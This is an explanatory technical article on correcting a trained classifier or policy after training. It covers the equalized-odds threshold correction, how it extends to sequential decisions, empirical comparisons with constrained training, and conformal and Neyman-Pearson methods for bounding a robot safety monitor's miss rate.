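# Enforcing safety constraints on a trained policy by correcting its decisions after training

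## What does it mean to correct a trained policy without retraining it?

Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. It is useful when a model works well but breaks some requirement, such as a limit on its errors. The best-known method comes from fairness research. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to adjust a model's yes-or-no decisions so that its error rates are equal across demographic groups. This method treats decisions one at a time, but many systems take long sequences of actions in which each action affects what comes next. Safety requirements for these systems usually apply to the whole sequence. A delivery robot, for example, has to avoid pedestrians for the entire trip. Whether post-processing can enforce such requirements depends on how sequences differ from single decisions, and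 describing those differences precisely requires a few terms.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here positive and negative. Most classifiers first compute a score $R$, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the case is truly positive, and then decide positive when $R > t$, where $t$ is a threshold. Lenders use credit scores this way. The scores that Hardt and colleagues studied run from 300 to 850, and American lenders commonly require 620 for a prime-rate loan. In the study's 2003 data, that cutoff corresponded to an 18% chance of falling at least 90 days behind on some debt within about two years.

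Two rates describe how such a rule errs. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases (people who would repay) that get the positive decision, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that get it. Raising the cutoff from 620 to 660 can lower these rates but cannot raise either one. Moving a threshold is about the simplest kind of post-processing because the formula that produces the scores stays the same.

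### Policies, runs and the states they visit

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, or from the history so far. A driver who refuels whenever the gauge drops below a quarter is following a policy. The standard model of the driver's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (fuel left, position on the road), actions (drive on, stop for fuel), rewards (progress minus time lost) and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because one can always enlarge the state to include the relevant past (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

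A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a single trip from driveway to destination. The state distribution records how often a policy visits each state: for the driver, the share of time on the road with a nearly empty tank. To draw a state from this distribution, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes, one takes a run at random, then a moment within it at random. In symbols, if $d^t_\pi(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, the state distribution is

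$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^t_\pi(s).$$

A classifier and a policy differ structurally in whether a decision affects later cases. Classification theory ordinarily assumes that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), so rejecting one applicant does not change the next. Murphy treats this as a special case of sequential decision making called the contextual bandit, in which the next state depends on neither the previous state nor the action, as when choosing an advertisement for a web page. In an MDP, the next state can depend on both. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the problem this creates for training: once a learner's actions influence its later inputs, the i.i.d. assumption fails, and so do the usual statistical guarantees.

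The same program can fit either description, depending on the setting. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of congestion on a network link, which is sound until someone uses it to reroute the traffic. In lending, a credit score cutoff of 620 is a classifier when applied to one afternoon's applications, but applying it for ten years in one town affects who builds a credit history and who comes back to apply. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes lending as an MDP with income levels as states, accepting or rejecting as actions, and the bank's profit as reward.

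### What a correction changes

The probability of a run makes the dependence explicit. Leaving out the terms for rewards, Murphy's formula for a run $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ is

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $p_0$ gives the chance of each starting state, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ the chance that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $p_S$ the chance of each next state. The last of these belongs to the environment and no policy affects it, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) stresses. A correction therefore replaces $\pi$ by some corrected policy $\tilde\pi$ and leaves every other factor as it was. For any run the original policy could have produced, the probability changes by the ratio

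$$\frac{\tilde p(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Because the ratio is a product, small changes accumulate. If a correction halves the probability of some action and a run contains that action three times, those three steps alone multiply the ratio by one eighth.

The states change too, though only indirectly. The chance of being in state $s'$ at the next step is a sum over every way of getting there:

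$$d^{t+1}_{\tilde\pi}(s') = \sum_{s} d^{t}_{\tilde\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\, p_S(s' \mid s, a).$$

Suppose the driver is low on fuel, passes the next station nine times in ten, and then has a 20% chance of running out on the stretch after it. The chance of an empty tank one step later is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a correction makes the driver stop nine times in ten instead, the chance of an empty tank falls to 0.02, and the chance of a refilled one rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The correction changes the choice in only one state, but it shifts the distribution over the rest of the trip toward more full tanks, fewer breakdowns, and more late arrivals.

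### Why people correct the outputs

When a model breaks a requirement, one can change the training data, for instance by giving some examples more weight, or build the requirement into the training objective. One can also leave the data and training alone and correct the model's outputs.

Often, correcting the model's outputs is the only option. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, notes that a vendor retrains on its own schedule, and that a model behind a programming interface returns predictions without details of how it was built. The buyer of such a model cannot adjust its weights. Correcting outputs also avoids a round of retraining that may be slow and expensive. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments (*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2023), one popular method that builds the constraint into training took about ten times as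 long to fit as the unconstrained model. They also note that one implementation of post-processing serves any model that produces scores, whereas many training methods work only with particular kinds of model.

There are also institutional reasons to correct a policy rather than retrain it. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where nobody wants to replace the existing policy wholesale, such as a decision rule that a regulator has already approved or a clinical workflow that the staff know well. A light wrapper that overrides the policy only where necessary to meet a risk limit preserves most of what people trust. An auditor can also examine the wrapper separately, which is far easier than examining a neural network. The threshold correction of Hardt and colleagues needs only aggregate statistics about scores, groups and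 outcomes, so the people who compute it need not see individual records.

Correcting a model after training may not reduce accuracy more than enforcing fairness during training does. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets and found that taking the most accurate model and adjusting its thresholds matched or beat every alternative they could run, at every level of fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that methods acting during training typically reach the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness. Cruz and Hardt's comparison is more convincing because it corrects for differences in the quality of the base models that competing methods start from. However, it covers tabular data and one-off predictions, so it is not evidence about policies. Corrections can also do harm. Narla applied a standard threshold correction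 in eight evaluations and found that it made the disparity worse in three of the four cases where the groups already received nearly equal treatment.

### Four kinds of constraint

"Safe" can mean several things, and the prospects for post-processing depend heavily on which of them is at stake.

A constraint on error rates caps them or requires them to be equal. Equalized odds, the requirement behind the best-known correction, says that the true and false positive rates must be the same in every group. With $\hat Y$ for the decision, $Y$ for the truth and $A$ for the group,

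$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

A simple cap, such as a limit of one missed tumour in a hundred, is also a constraint of this kind. These constraints apply to averages over a population of cases, so any particular case can still go wrong.

Other requirements forbid the system from ever entering certain states, such as having an empty tank on the motorway or a robot arm in the space where a person is standing. *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a constraint as $c(s_{t+1}) = 0$ at every step, where $c$ is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and notes that this amounts to giving each state its own list of permitted actions. Post-processing removes any action that is not on the list, but the list can be empty. A driver with fuel for ten kilometres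 and thirty to go in either direction has already made the mistake and has no good action left.

A budget limits the total cost of a run. If $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b,$$

for example at most an hour of detours per trip. This version holds on average over runs; a budget that no single run may exceed is stricter. Ross and colleagues write the expected total as $T$ times the average cost over the state distribution, $T\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[C_\pi(s)]$, where $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of the policy's action in $s$. The policy appears in that expression twice, once in the cost of each state and once in how often the state occurs. A correction that makes every state cheaper can still raise the total if it steers the run towards expensive states.

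Finally, a constraint may apply to a rate measured over a whole run, such as the share of creditworthy applicants a bank approves over ten years. This resembles an error rate, but the policy also affects the denominator, because the number of creditworthy applicants in year five depends partly on the loans made in year one. Gohar and colleagues survey related criteria that compare groups on totals accumulated over time. One of these, return parity, requires that the expected long-run rewards of two groups differ by no more than a set amount.

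### The question

Some corrections satisfy a constraint trivially. A bank that refuses every applicant meets equalized odds perfectly, and a car that never leaves the garage can't run out of fuel on the road. A good correction meets the constraint while keeping the policy nearly as useful as it was before.

Joshi and colleagues give a rather complete answer for one-off decisions. They look for the corrected rule that agrees with the original as often as possible while keeping the probability of a serious loss below a chosen limit. They prove that the best such rule keeps the original action unless switching to the safest available action would reduce the risk by more than some threshold. They tested an estimated version on chest X-rays, where the options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. The original rule incurred a serious loss in 4% of cases. Switching 6% of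 cases to additional testing lowered this to the 2% limit and raised the average loss from 0.53 to 0.63. Sending everyone for additional testing would have eliminated serious losses but raised the average loss to 3.42.

Their guarantees assume that cases are i.i.d. or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the order of steps in a run carries a great deal. Let $\pi$ be a trained policy that nobody may alter, and let a corrector be any function that receives the action $\pi$ proposes, or its probabilities over actions, and returns the action the system takes. In a per-decision correction, the function's output depends on neither earlier decisions nor later consequences. More elaborate correctors also use a record of the run so far or, in programs known as filters, a prediction of where the proposed action leads. Which of the four kinds of constraint can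 a corrector enforce, what must it have access to, and how much expected reward does the corrected policy lose compared with $\pi$?

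## How does the equalized-odds correction work on one-off decisions?

The method of Hardt and colleagues changes some of a trained classifier's decisions so that true and false positive rates are equal across groups, a condition called equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, and it sets no condition on people who would default.

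A perfectly accurate classifier satisfies both requirements. It usually fails demographic parity, an older criterion that requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, because the share of members who are truly positive often differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of the newer criteria, since a lender can meet them at a lower cost by collecting better information and predicting more accurately.

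### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

The corrected classifier is a derived predictor, meaning that it uses only the original output, the group and random chance. Everything else about the case, such as an applicant's income, affects the corrected decision only through the original output. With two groups and a yes-or-no output, four probabilities describe every possible derived predictor $\tilde Y$. For each group $a$ they are

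$$p_a = \Pr(\tilde Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 1, A = a), \qquad q_a = \Pr(\tilde Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 0, A = a),$$

the chance that a positive decision stays positive and the chance that a negative one becomes positive. If the original false and true positive rates in group $a$ are $F_a$ and $T_a$, the corrected rates are

$$\tilde F_a = p_a F_a + q_a (1 - F_a), \qquad \tilde T_a = p_a T_a + q_a (1 - T_a).$$

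We can plot each group as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Leaving every decision alone gives $(F_a, T_a)$, and reversing every decision gives $(1 - F_a, 1 - T_a)$. Always deciding negative gives $(0,0)$, and always deciding positive gives $(1,1)$. Any other choice of $p_a$ and $q_a$ is a mixture of these four, so the reachable points fill the polygon with these corners.

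Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two polygons overlap. The best correction is the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, so finding that point is a small linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. The program's coefficients come from the joint distribution of $\hat Y$, $A$ and $Y$, which is how often each combination of decision, group and truth occurs.

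Suppose a monitor flags dangerous actions by a delivery robot in two contexts, on pavements (context 0) and at road crossings (context 1). The contexts serve as the groups. In context 0 the monitor detects 80% of dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. In context 1 the figures are 60% and 10%. Half the actions in each context are dangerous, so the monitor is right 80% of the time in context 0 and 75% in context 1. Missing a dangerous action is treated as equally bad as raising a false alarm.

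The upper edge of the polygon for context 0 runs from the origin to $(0.20, 0.80)$ along the line $T = 4F$. For context 1, the upper edge runs from $(0.10, 0.60)$ to $(1,1)$ along $T = 0.60 + \tfrac{4}{9}(F - 0.10)$. The lines cross at $F = 0.15625$ and $T = 0.625$, and this corner of the overlap is the optimum. Moving left would lose four points of detection for each point of false alarms removed, and moving right would gain less than half a point of detection for each point of false alarms added.

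The correction reaches the corner in context 0 by keeping a random $0.625 / 0.80 = 78.125\%$ of the flags. In context 1, it keeps all flags and also flags 6.25% of the unflagged actions, which raises detection to $0.60 + 0.0625 \times 0.40 = 0.625$ and false alarms to $0.10 + 0.0625 \times 0.90 = 0.15625$. Both contexts now have the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the monitor is right 73.4% of the time in each.

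The corrected monitor does worse than the original in both contexts. Of every 1,000 actions in context 0, it misses about 188 dangerous ones, up from 100 before the correction. In context 1 it misses slightly fewer, but about seven in ten of the added flags fall on safe actions. Equalizing the rates does not establish that the monitor is safer.

The result also depends on the weight given to a missed danger relative to a false alarm. In this example, the same corner stays optimal as long as a missed danger has between 0.25 and 2.25 times the weight of a false alarm. Equalized odds also permits flagging every action in both contexts, which is the best correction above that range, and flagging nothing, which is the best correction below it.

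### Correcting scores

A score contains more information than the decision made from it. Lowering the threshold on a score traces a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A more informative score has a curve that bends further towards the upper left corner. Each group has its own curve, and a fixed threshold for a group selects one point on it.

The two groups' curves may meet only at their ends. If they cross elsewhere, the crossing may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error. Fixed thresholds can therefore fail to give both groups the same pair of rates, even when each group has its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing the threshold. They choose two thresholds for the group, decide positive above the upper one and negative below the lower one, and flip a weighted coin for cases in between. This reaches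 any point on the straight line between two points of the curve, and so any point under the curve and above the diagonal. The best common point lies on the lower of the two curves (after straightening any dents in them), so the group with the less informative score determines how accurate the decisions can be for both groups.

Equal opportunity is easier because the two points need only be at the same height. A continuous ROC curve passes through every height from 0 to 1, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. This requires a score, but the robot's monitor gives only a flag or no flag, so its ROC curve has a single useful point. If the two contexts are equally common, the best equal-opportunity correction leaves context 1 alone and randomly drops a quarter of the flags in context 0, which lowers the detection rate there to 60%, the same as in context 1.

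Could a better-designed classifier avoid the coin? Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out when a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can satisfy equalized odds. The inputs it accepts must have the same total probability in every group, both among truly positive cases and among truly negative ones. Training for accuracy does nothing to bring this about, and they conclude that such classifiers will generally fail. They also prove that randomized corrections can succeed without resorting to a trivial rule, provided the original classifier is informative. (It has to be informative within each group, a proviso that matters below.)

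A fixed rule, with no random decisions, is sometimes enough. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, studied the most accurate classifier whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance. Under a continuity condition, a fixed rule achieves this optimum. The rule can use all the features of a case, so small differences between cases settle decisions that would otherwise be random. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need for randomness even when the rule used only a separate threshold for each group.

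Avoiding random decisions has practical value. Tang and Zhang worry about using them where the stakes for individuals are high, because two people with identical records can get different answers. Randomness also complicates testing. Narla found that identical runs of a threshold correction gave different results because the software left the random seed unset by default.

### What the method guarantees

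The main guarantee concerns an ideal score, $R^*(x,a) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X = x, A = a)$, the true probability that a case with features $x$ in group $a$ is positive. Statisticians call this score Bayes optimal because no other function of the features predicts $Y$ with a smaller squared error. Hardt and colleagues state in Proposition 5.2 that an optimal equalized-odds predictor can be derived from $R^*$ and the group alone. With the ideal score, therefore, using the features again or training with the constraint in mind would not improve the predictor.

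The proof shows that a derived predictor can match any classifier that satisfies the constraint, including one that uses every feature. For a case with ideal score $r$ in group $a$, this predictor draws the features of a random case with the same score and group, and returns the classifier's decision on those features instead of the original ones. It is a derived predictor because it uses only score, group and chance. Both cases have the same probability $r$ of being positive, so each combination of decision, group and true outcome occurs exactly as often as it does with the classifier. The two therefore have the same error rates and expected loss.

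Real scores are not ideal. Theorem 5.6 bounds the loss that results. For an actual score $\hat R$ there is a derived equalized-odds predictor $\tilde Y$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\tilde Y, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*, Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat R, R^*),$$

where $Y^*$ is the best equalized-odds predictor of all and $\ell$ is a loss between 0 and 1. The distance $d_K$ is the largest difference, over all thresholds and groups, between a true or false positive rate of the actual score and that of the ideal one. If no rate is off by more than 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.028. Nobody knows $R^*$ in practice, so the theorem is more a reason to seek accurate scores than a figure to compute. It also measures the shortfall from the best fair predictor, which may itself be poor.

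The correction is also limited because it uses only decisions, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which these have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the best unconstrained score uses group membership as a clue, which looks like profiling. In the other, the score uses income, which directly determines the chance of repayment and happens to vary by group. The correction treats the two situations alike, though many people would judge them differently.

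### The credit study

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They modelled a lender who profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means a bad loan costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good customer. They then computed the most profitable score thresholds under each fairness requirement.

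| Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| None, so each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold for all groups costs the lender almost no profit, but among applicants who would not default, black applicants qualify much less often than white or Asian applicants. Equal opportunity removes that gap but costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, while equalized odds costs 19.8%.

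The difference arises because the score predicts default most accurately for white applicants, who are the majority. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that accuracy to avoid bad loans, but equalized odds rules this out because it also requires equal false positive rates. The lender then has to classify everyone as inaccurately as the group for which the score works worst, which makes it slightly harder for applicants in every group who would repay to get a loan. The robot's monitor lost accuracy in both contexts for a similar reason.

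### Is it better to build the constraint into training?

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, including Srebro, one of the correction's inventors, argued in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that a correction after training can end up far from the best fair predictor. In their example, the truth $Y$ is a fair coin toss. The group $A$ matches $Y$ with probability $1 - \epsilon$, and a single feature $X$ matches it with probability $1 - 2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the group matches $Y$ 95% of the time and the feature 90%.

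A classifier trained for accuracy alone will use the group and ignore the feature, so it predicts yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other. Its output is constant within each group and gives a correction no information to use. The only derived predictors that satisfy equalized odds are therefore those whose predictions are independent of the true label, and they are wrong half the time. Predicting with $X$ alone also satisfies equalized odds and is wrong only 10% of the time. In general, the corrected predictor has a loss of at least 0.5, while the best predictor satisfying equalized odds has a loss of at most $2\epsilon$.

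This is consistent with Proposition 5.2, which is about correcting an ideal score rather than a decision. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, the ideal score in group 1 is 0.99 when $X = 1$ and 0.68 when $X = 0$. In group 0 it is 0.32 and 0.01. A cutoff of 0.5 for everyone discards the score's information about $X$ and reproduces the useless classifier. A cutoff of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 gives exactly the fair predictor $\tilde Y = X$.

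But keeping the score does not always help. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to very few features, and training for squared error again selects the group and discards $X$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the best fair model under that limit has a squared error of at most 0.09, while the corrected model's is 0.25, no better than guessing. Tang and Zhang prove a related result for yes-or-no classifiers. They show that correcting the output of an unconstrained classifier amounts to training under the fairness constraint plus some unnecessary constraints. Constrained training therefore does at least as well when it has the same objective and features.

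Woodworth and colleagues criticize this kind of correction but still use it in their own method. They split the data in two, train on one half with an approximate fairness constraint, and then use the other half for a correction that reduces the remaining differences. The procedure makes nearly the best possible use of the data, but they also prove that training under such a constraint is computationally intractable in general. This limits the practical value of constrained training's theoretical advantage, because the training can't generally be carried out exactly.

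Cruz and Hardt found none of these bad cases in real data in the comparison of 11,000 models described earlier. Their main contribution was a way to compare methods that start from different models. A model trained for fairness may be less accurate than an ordinary one but have smaller differences between groups, so neither is plainly better. To measure how accurate the fairness-trained model's underlying scores are, Cruz and Hardt choose group thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call "unprocessing". They also wrote a linear program for corrections that let the groups' error rates differ by a set tolerance. Earlier studies had often compared corrections with exactly equal rates against training methods that achieved only approximate equality.

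On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores after unprocessing came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt take this to mean that the method helped by finding better scores, which thresholds could then turn into any desired balance of accuracy and fairness. The counterexamples did not arise, they suggest, because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, come close to the ideal score on tabular data.

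The two sides are compatible, because Woodworth and colleagues show that correction can fail badly, while Cruz and Hardt show that it rarely does when an accurate score is available. The objection matters more for someone who has only a yes-or-no alarm, or a score from a very restricted model, than for someone correcting a good credit score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hardt helped invent and defend the method, so tests by others are useful. Their results are mixed. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from American census records, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy for a training-time method and 80.3% for the equalized-odds correction, with nearly the same remaining disparity. This is evidence for training with the constraint, but the comparison covers only the finished models. Without unprocessing, one cannot tell whether the three-point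 gap comes from the correction or from less accurate underlying scores.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by adapting a training-time method to adjust the predictions of a finished model. On three standard datasets, the adjusted models achieved almost the same balance of accuracy and fairness as models trained with the original method. Correcting a model both during and after training seems to add little. In tests on two tabular datasets, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) found that training towards equalized odds and then correcting the output mostly gave results between those of the two methods alone.

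Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight interventions on four datasets, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. The equalized-odds correction was among the most reliable, and corrections after training generally gave the steadiest balance of fairness and accuracy. However, they studied a narrower question, training the models on synthetic records whose privacy protection adds noise. In the main experiments, they also tuned the corrections on real held-out records, an advantage that methods acting before or during training did not have.

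In Narla's evaluations, applying the equalized-odds constraint narrowed the gap between groups in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. In the best case, the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.007 for a gradient boosting model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. The gap grew in the other six cases. Four of these had started with a gap below 0.08, including one random forest, and the other two were also random forests.

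The random forest results plausibly arose because Narla chose the thresholds on the training records. A random forest can fit those records almost perfectly, which left almost no errors to correct. Narla tested this explanation for demographic parity on a small set of student records. Thresholds chosen on the training data widened a random forest's demographic parity gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds chosen on held-out data reduced it to 0.007.

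Very small groups also made the gap in error rates hard to measure. One test set, of criminal defendants, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Before any correction, a gradient boosting model appeared to have a gap of 1.0, the largest possible. Without these eight people, the gap was 0.296. In groups this small, one person's result can determine the measured error rate, so a correction based on that rate mostly responds to noise.

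McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, found similar difficulties with six other corrections, which they applied to student records from a Canadian college. They built a model to predict which students would finish their programmes, then treated it as a vendor's product whose internals the college could not access. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the differences. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The corrections worked poorly for the 154 students, out of 168,550, whose gender was missing, undisclosed or non-binary.

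None of these studies overturns Cruz and Hardt's result, which is based on datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records. But they show that the result depends on accurate scores, thresholds chosen on fresh data, and enough cases in every group.

### What the correction takes for granted

The correction has to know which group each case belongs to when the decision is made. For the robot's monitor, something must reliably distinguish a pavement from a crossing before the monitor can decide whether to drop a flag. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this requirement by estimating from a case's features how likely each combination of group and truth is. It then reverses the decisions where doing so would reduce the disparity most relative to the accuracy lost. On three datasets, one of them of face images, it performed about as well as or better than existing methods. However, it needs the features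 and a second model, so it lacks one advantage of the original method, which needs only an output and a group.

The designer must also know the true outcomes for a sample of past cases in every group. Lenders learn within about two years whether a borrower has defaulted. Other outcomes are harder to observe, and earlier decisions may have altered them. The college that McConvey and colleagues studied had long offered support programmes, but the researchers had no records of which students received help. Some students who succeeded might have failed without that help, so the data may understate their risk of failing.

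Rare outcomes make the problem harder. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and assume that the joint distribution is known. Woodworth and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases would suffice to tell exactly equal rates from a gap of at least $\alpha$, with a probability of error below $\delta$:

$$n > \frac{16 \ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2 \min_{y,a} P_{ya}},$$

where $P_{ya}$ is the share of cases with truth $y$ in group $a$. For the robot's monitor, with equally common contexts and half the actions dangerous, detecting a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 41,000 labelled actions by this formula. If only one action in a thousand were a dangerous action at a crossing, the figure would be about 10 million. The formula is cautious, and fewer cases may do, but the number needed grows in proportion as the rarest combination becomes rarer.

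The method also assumes that the joint distribution of outputs, groups and true labels stays fixed after the correction takes effect. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomized corrections of this kind as a benchmark for the case where people's behaviour does not change, then considers how people respond to the stakes of a classification.

If dangerous actions become rarer but the monitor's own rates stay the same in each context, the corrected rates remain equal, although the chosen point may no longer be the best one. If the monitor's rates change, the equality fails. Suppose false alarms on pavements rise from 20% to 30% after the designer has computed the four probabilities. Keeping 78.125% of the flags now gives a false alarm rate of 23.4% there, compared with 15.6% at crossings. For separate decisions, the designer can measure the rates again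 and solve the linear program again. But a robot's actions are not separate. When a flag blocks one of them, the robot stays where it is or takes another route, and it meets situations it would otherwise have missed. The correction can then change the rates it was computed from.

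## Can equal error rates serve as a safety constraint?

Equalized odds compares error rates between groups but doesn't limit how high they can be. A monitor that never flags anything satisfies equalized odds, even though it misses every dangerous action in every context. A safety constraint usually has to limit the error rates, for example by requiring the monitor to miss at most 5% of dangerous actions in each context.

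### Equalizing and bounding

For the delivery robot's monitor, equalizing error rates raises detection of dangerous actions at crossings by 2.5 percentage points but lowers it on pavements from 80% to 62.5%. With 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 safe actions in each context, the monitor misses 750 dangerous actions instead of 600 and raises about 313 false alarms instead of 300.

A 5% limit on misses produces a different result. Because this monitor gives only a flag or no flag, the only way to catch more dangerous actions is to flag some of the remaining actions at random. Reaching 95% detection means flagging 75% of the unflagged actions on pavements and 87.5% of those at crossings. The monitor would then raise false alarms on 80% of safe actions on pavements and 89% at crossings, and the robot would hardly move. The designer can see from this that the monitor is too weak for the job, which equalized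 odds would not reveal.

A limit on misses at least rules out a monitor that never flags anything, but a correction for equalized odds can produce a classifier close to that on real data. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) applied a variant of the equalized-odds correction to a classifier for calls to a child-welfare hotline, using a dataset of over 30,000 calls. The corrected classifier marked almost no calls as high-risk when they gave false positives more than 1.5 times the weight of false negatives, and marked every call as high-risk when they gave false negatives more than twice the weight of false positives.

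Equal error rates still matter when the concern is who bears the errors. If the robot misses 1% of dangerous actions in one neighbourhood and 5% in another, it meets a 5% limit, but residents of the second neighbourhood have a reasonable complaint. In criminal justice, Mishler and colleagues argue that equal error rates can prevent injustice by giving defendants who would not reoffend about the same chance of detention in every group, provided judges rely mainly on the risk score. A designer can first limit the error rate in each group and then limit the gap between groups.

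### Thresholds that bound an error rate

Neyman-Pearson classification minimizes one kind of error subject to a limit on the other. For the monitor, that means raising as few false alarms as possible while missing at most a share $\alpha$ of dangerous actions. Choosing the highest threshold that misses no more than $\alpha$ of a labelled sample of dangerous cases does not reliably meet this limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5% in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. The true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time, because a sample is roughly as likely to understate an error rate as to overstate it.

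Their remedy is a safety margin. Suppose that $n$ dangerous cases, none of them used in training, are available for setting the threshold, and that a candidate threshold misses $m$ of them. The probability that its true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The designer picks the largest $m$ that keeps this sum below a tolerance $\delta$. With 999 dangerous cases and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the threshold may miss at most 38 of them. With fewer than 59 cases, the guarantee cannot be established even if the threshold misses none.

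Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed, handles any bounded loss that cannot increase as the system becomes more cautious. If $\lambda$ measures caution (a higher $\lambda$ means a lower threshold for flagging), the method chooses

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$

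where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss. For missed dangers, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the condition becomes $(m+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. With 999 labelled dangerous cases and a 5% limit, $m + 1$ can be at most 50, and the threshold may allow at most 49 misses.

The extra 1 stands for the next dangerous action, which the formula counts as a miss in advance. If that action and the 999 labelled ones are exchangeable, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. A threshold chosen using all 1,000 scores to miss at most 50 actions would therefore miss the new one with probability at most 50/1,000. The designer doesn't know the new action's score, but counting it as a miss can only make the threshold more cautious.

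The resulting guarantee averages over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. If scores are continuous, a threshold with 49 misses in 999 has a true miss rate that averages 5% over repeated calibrations. In any one calibration, the true rate has about a 48% chance of exceeding 5% and usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%. The Neyman-Pearson rule allows 11 fewer misses because it guarantees with 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit. This stronger guarantee is usually more relevant to a safety case about one particular product.

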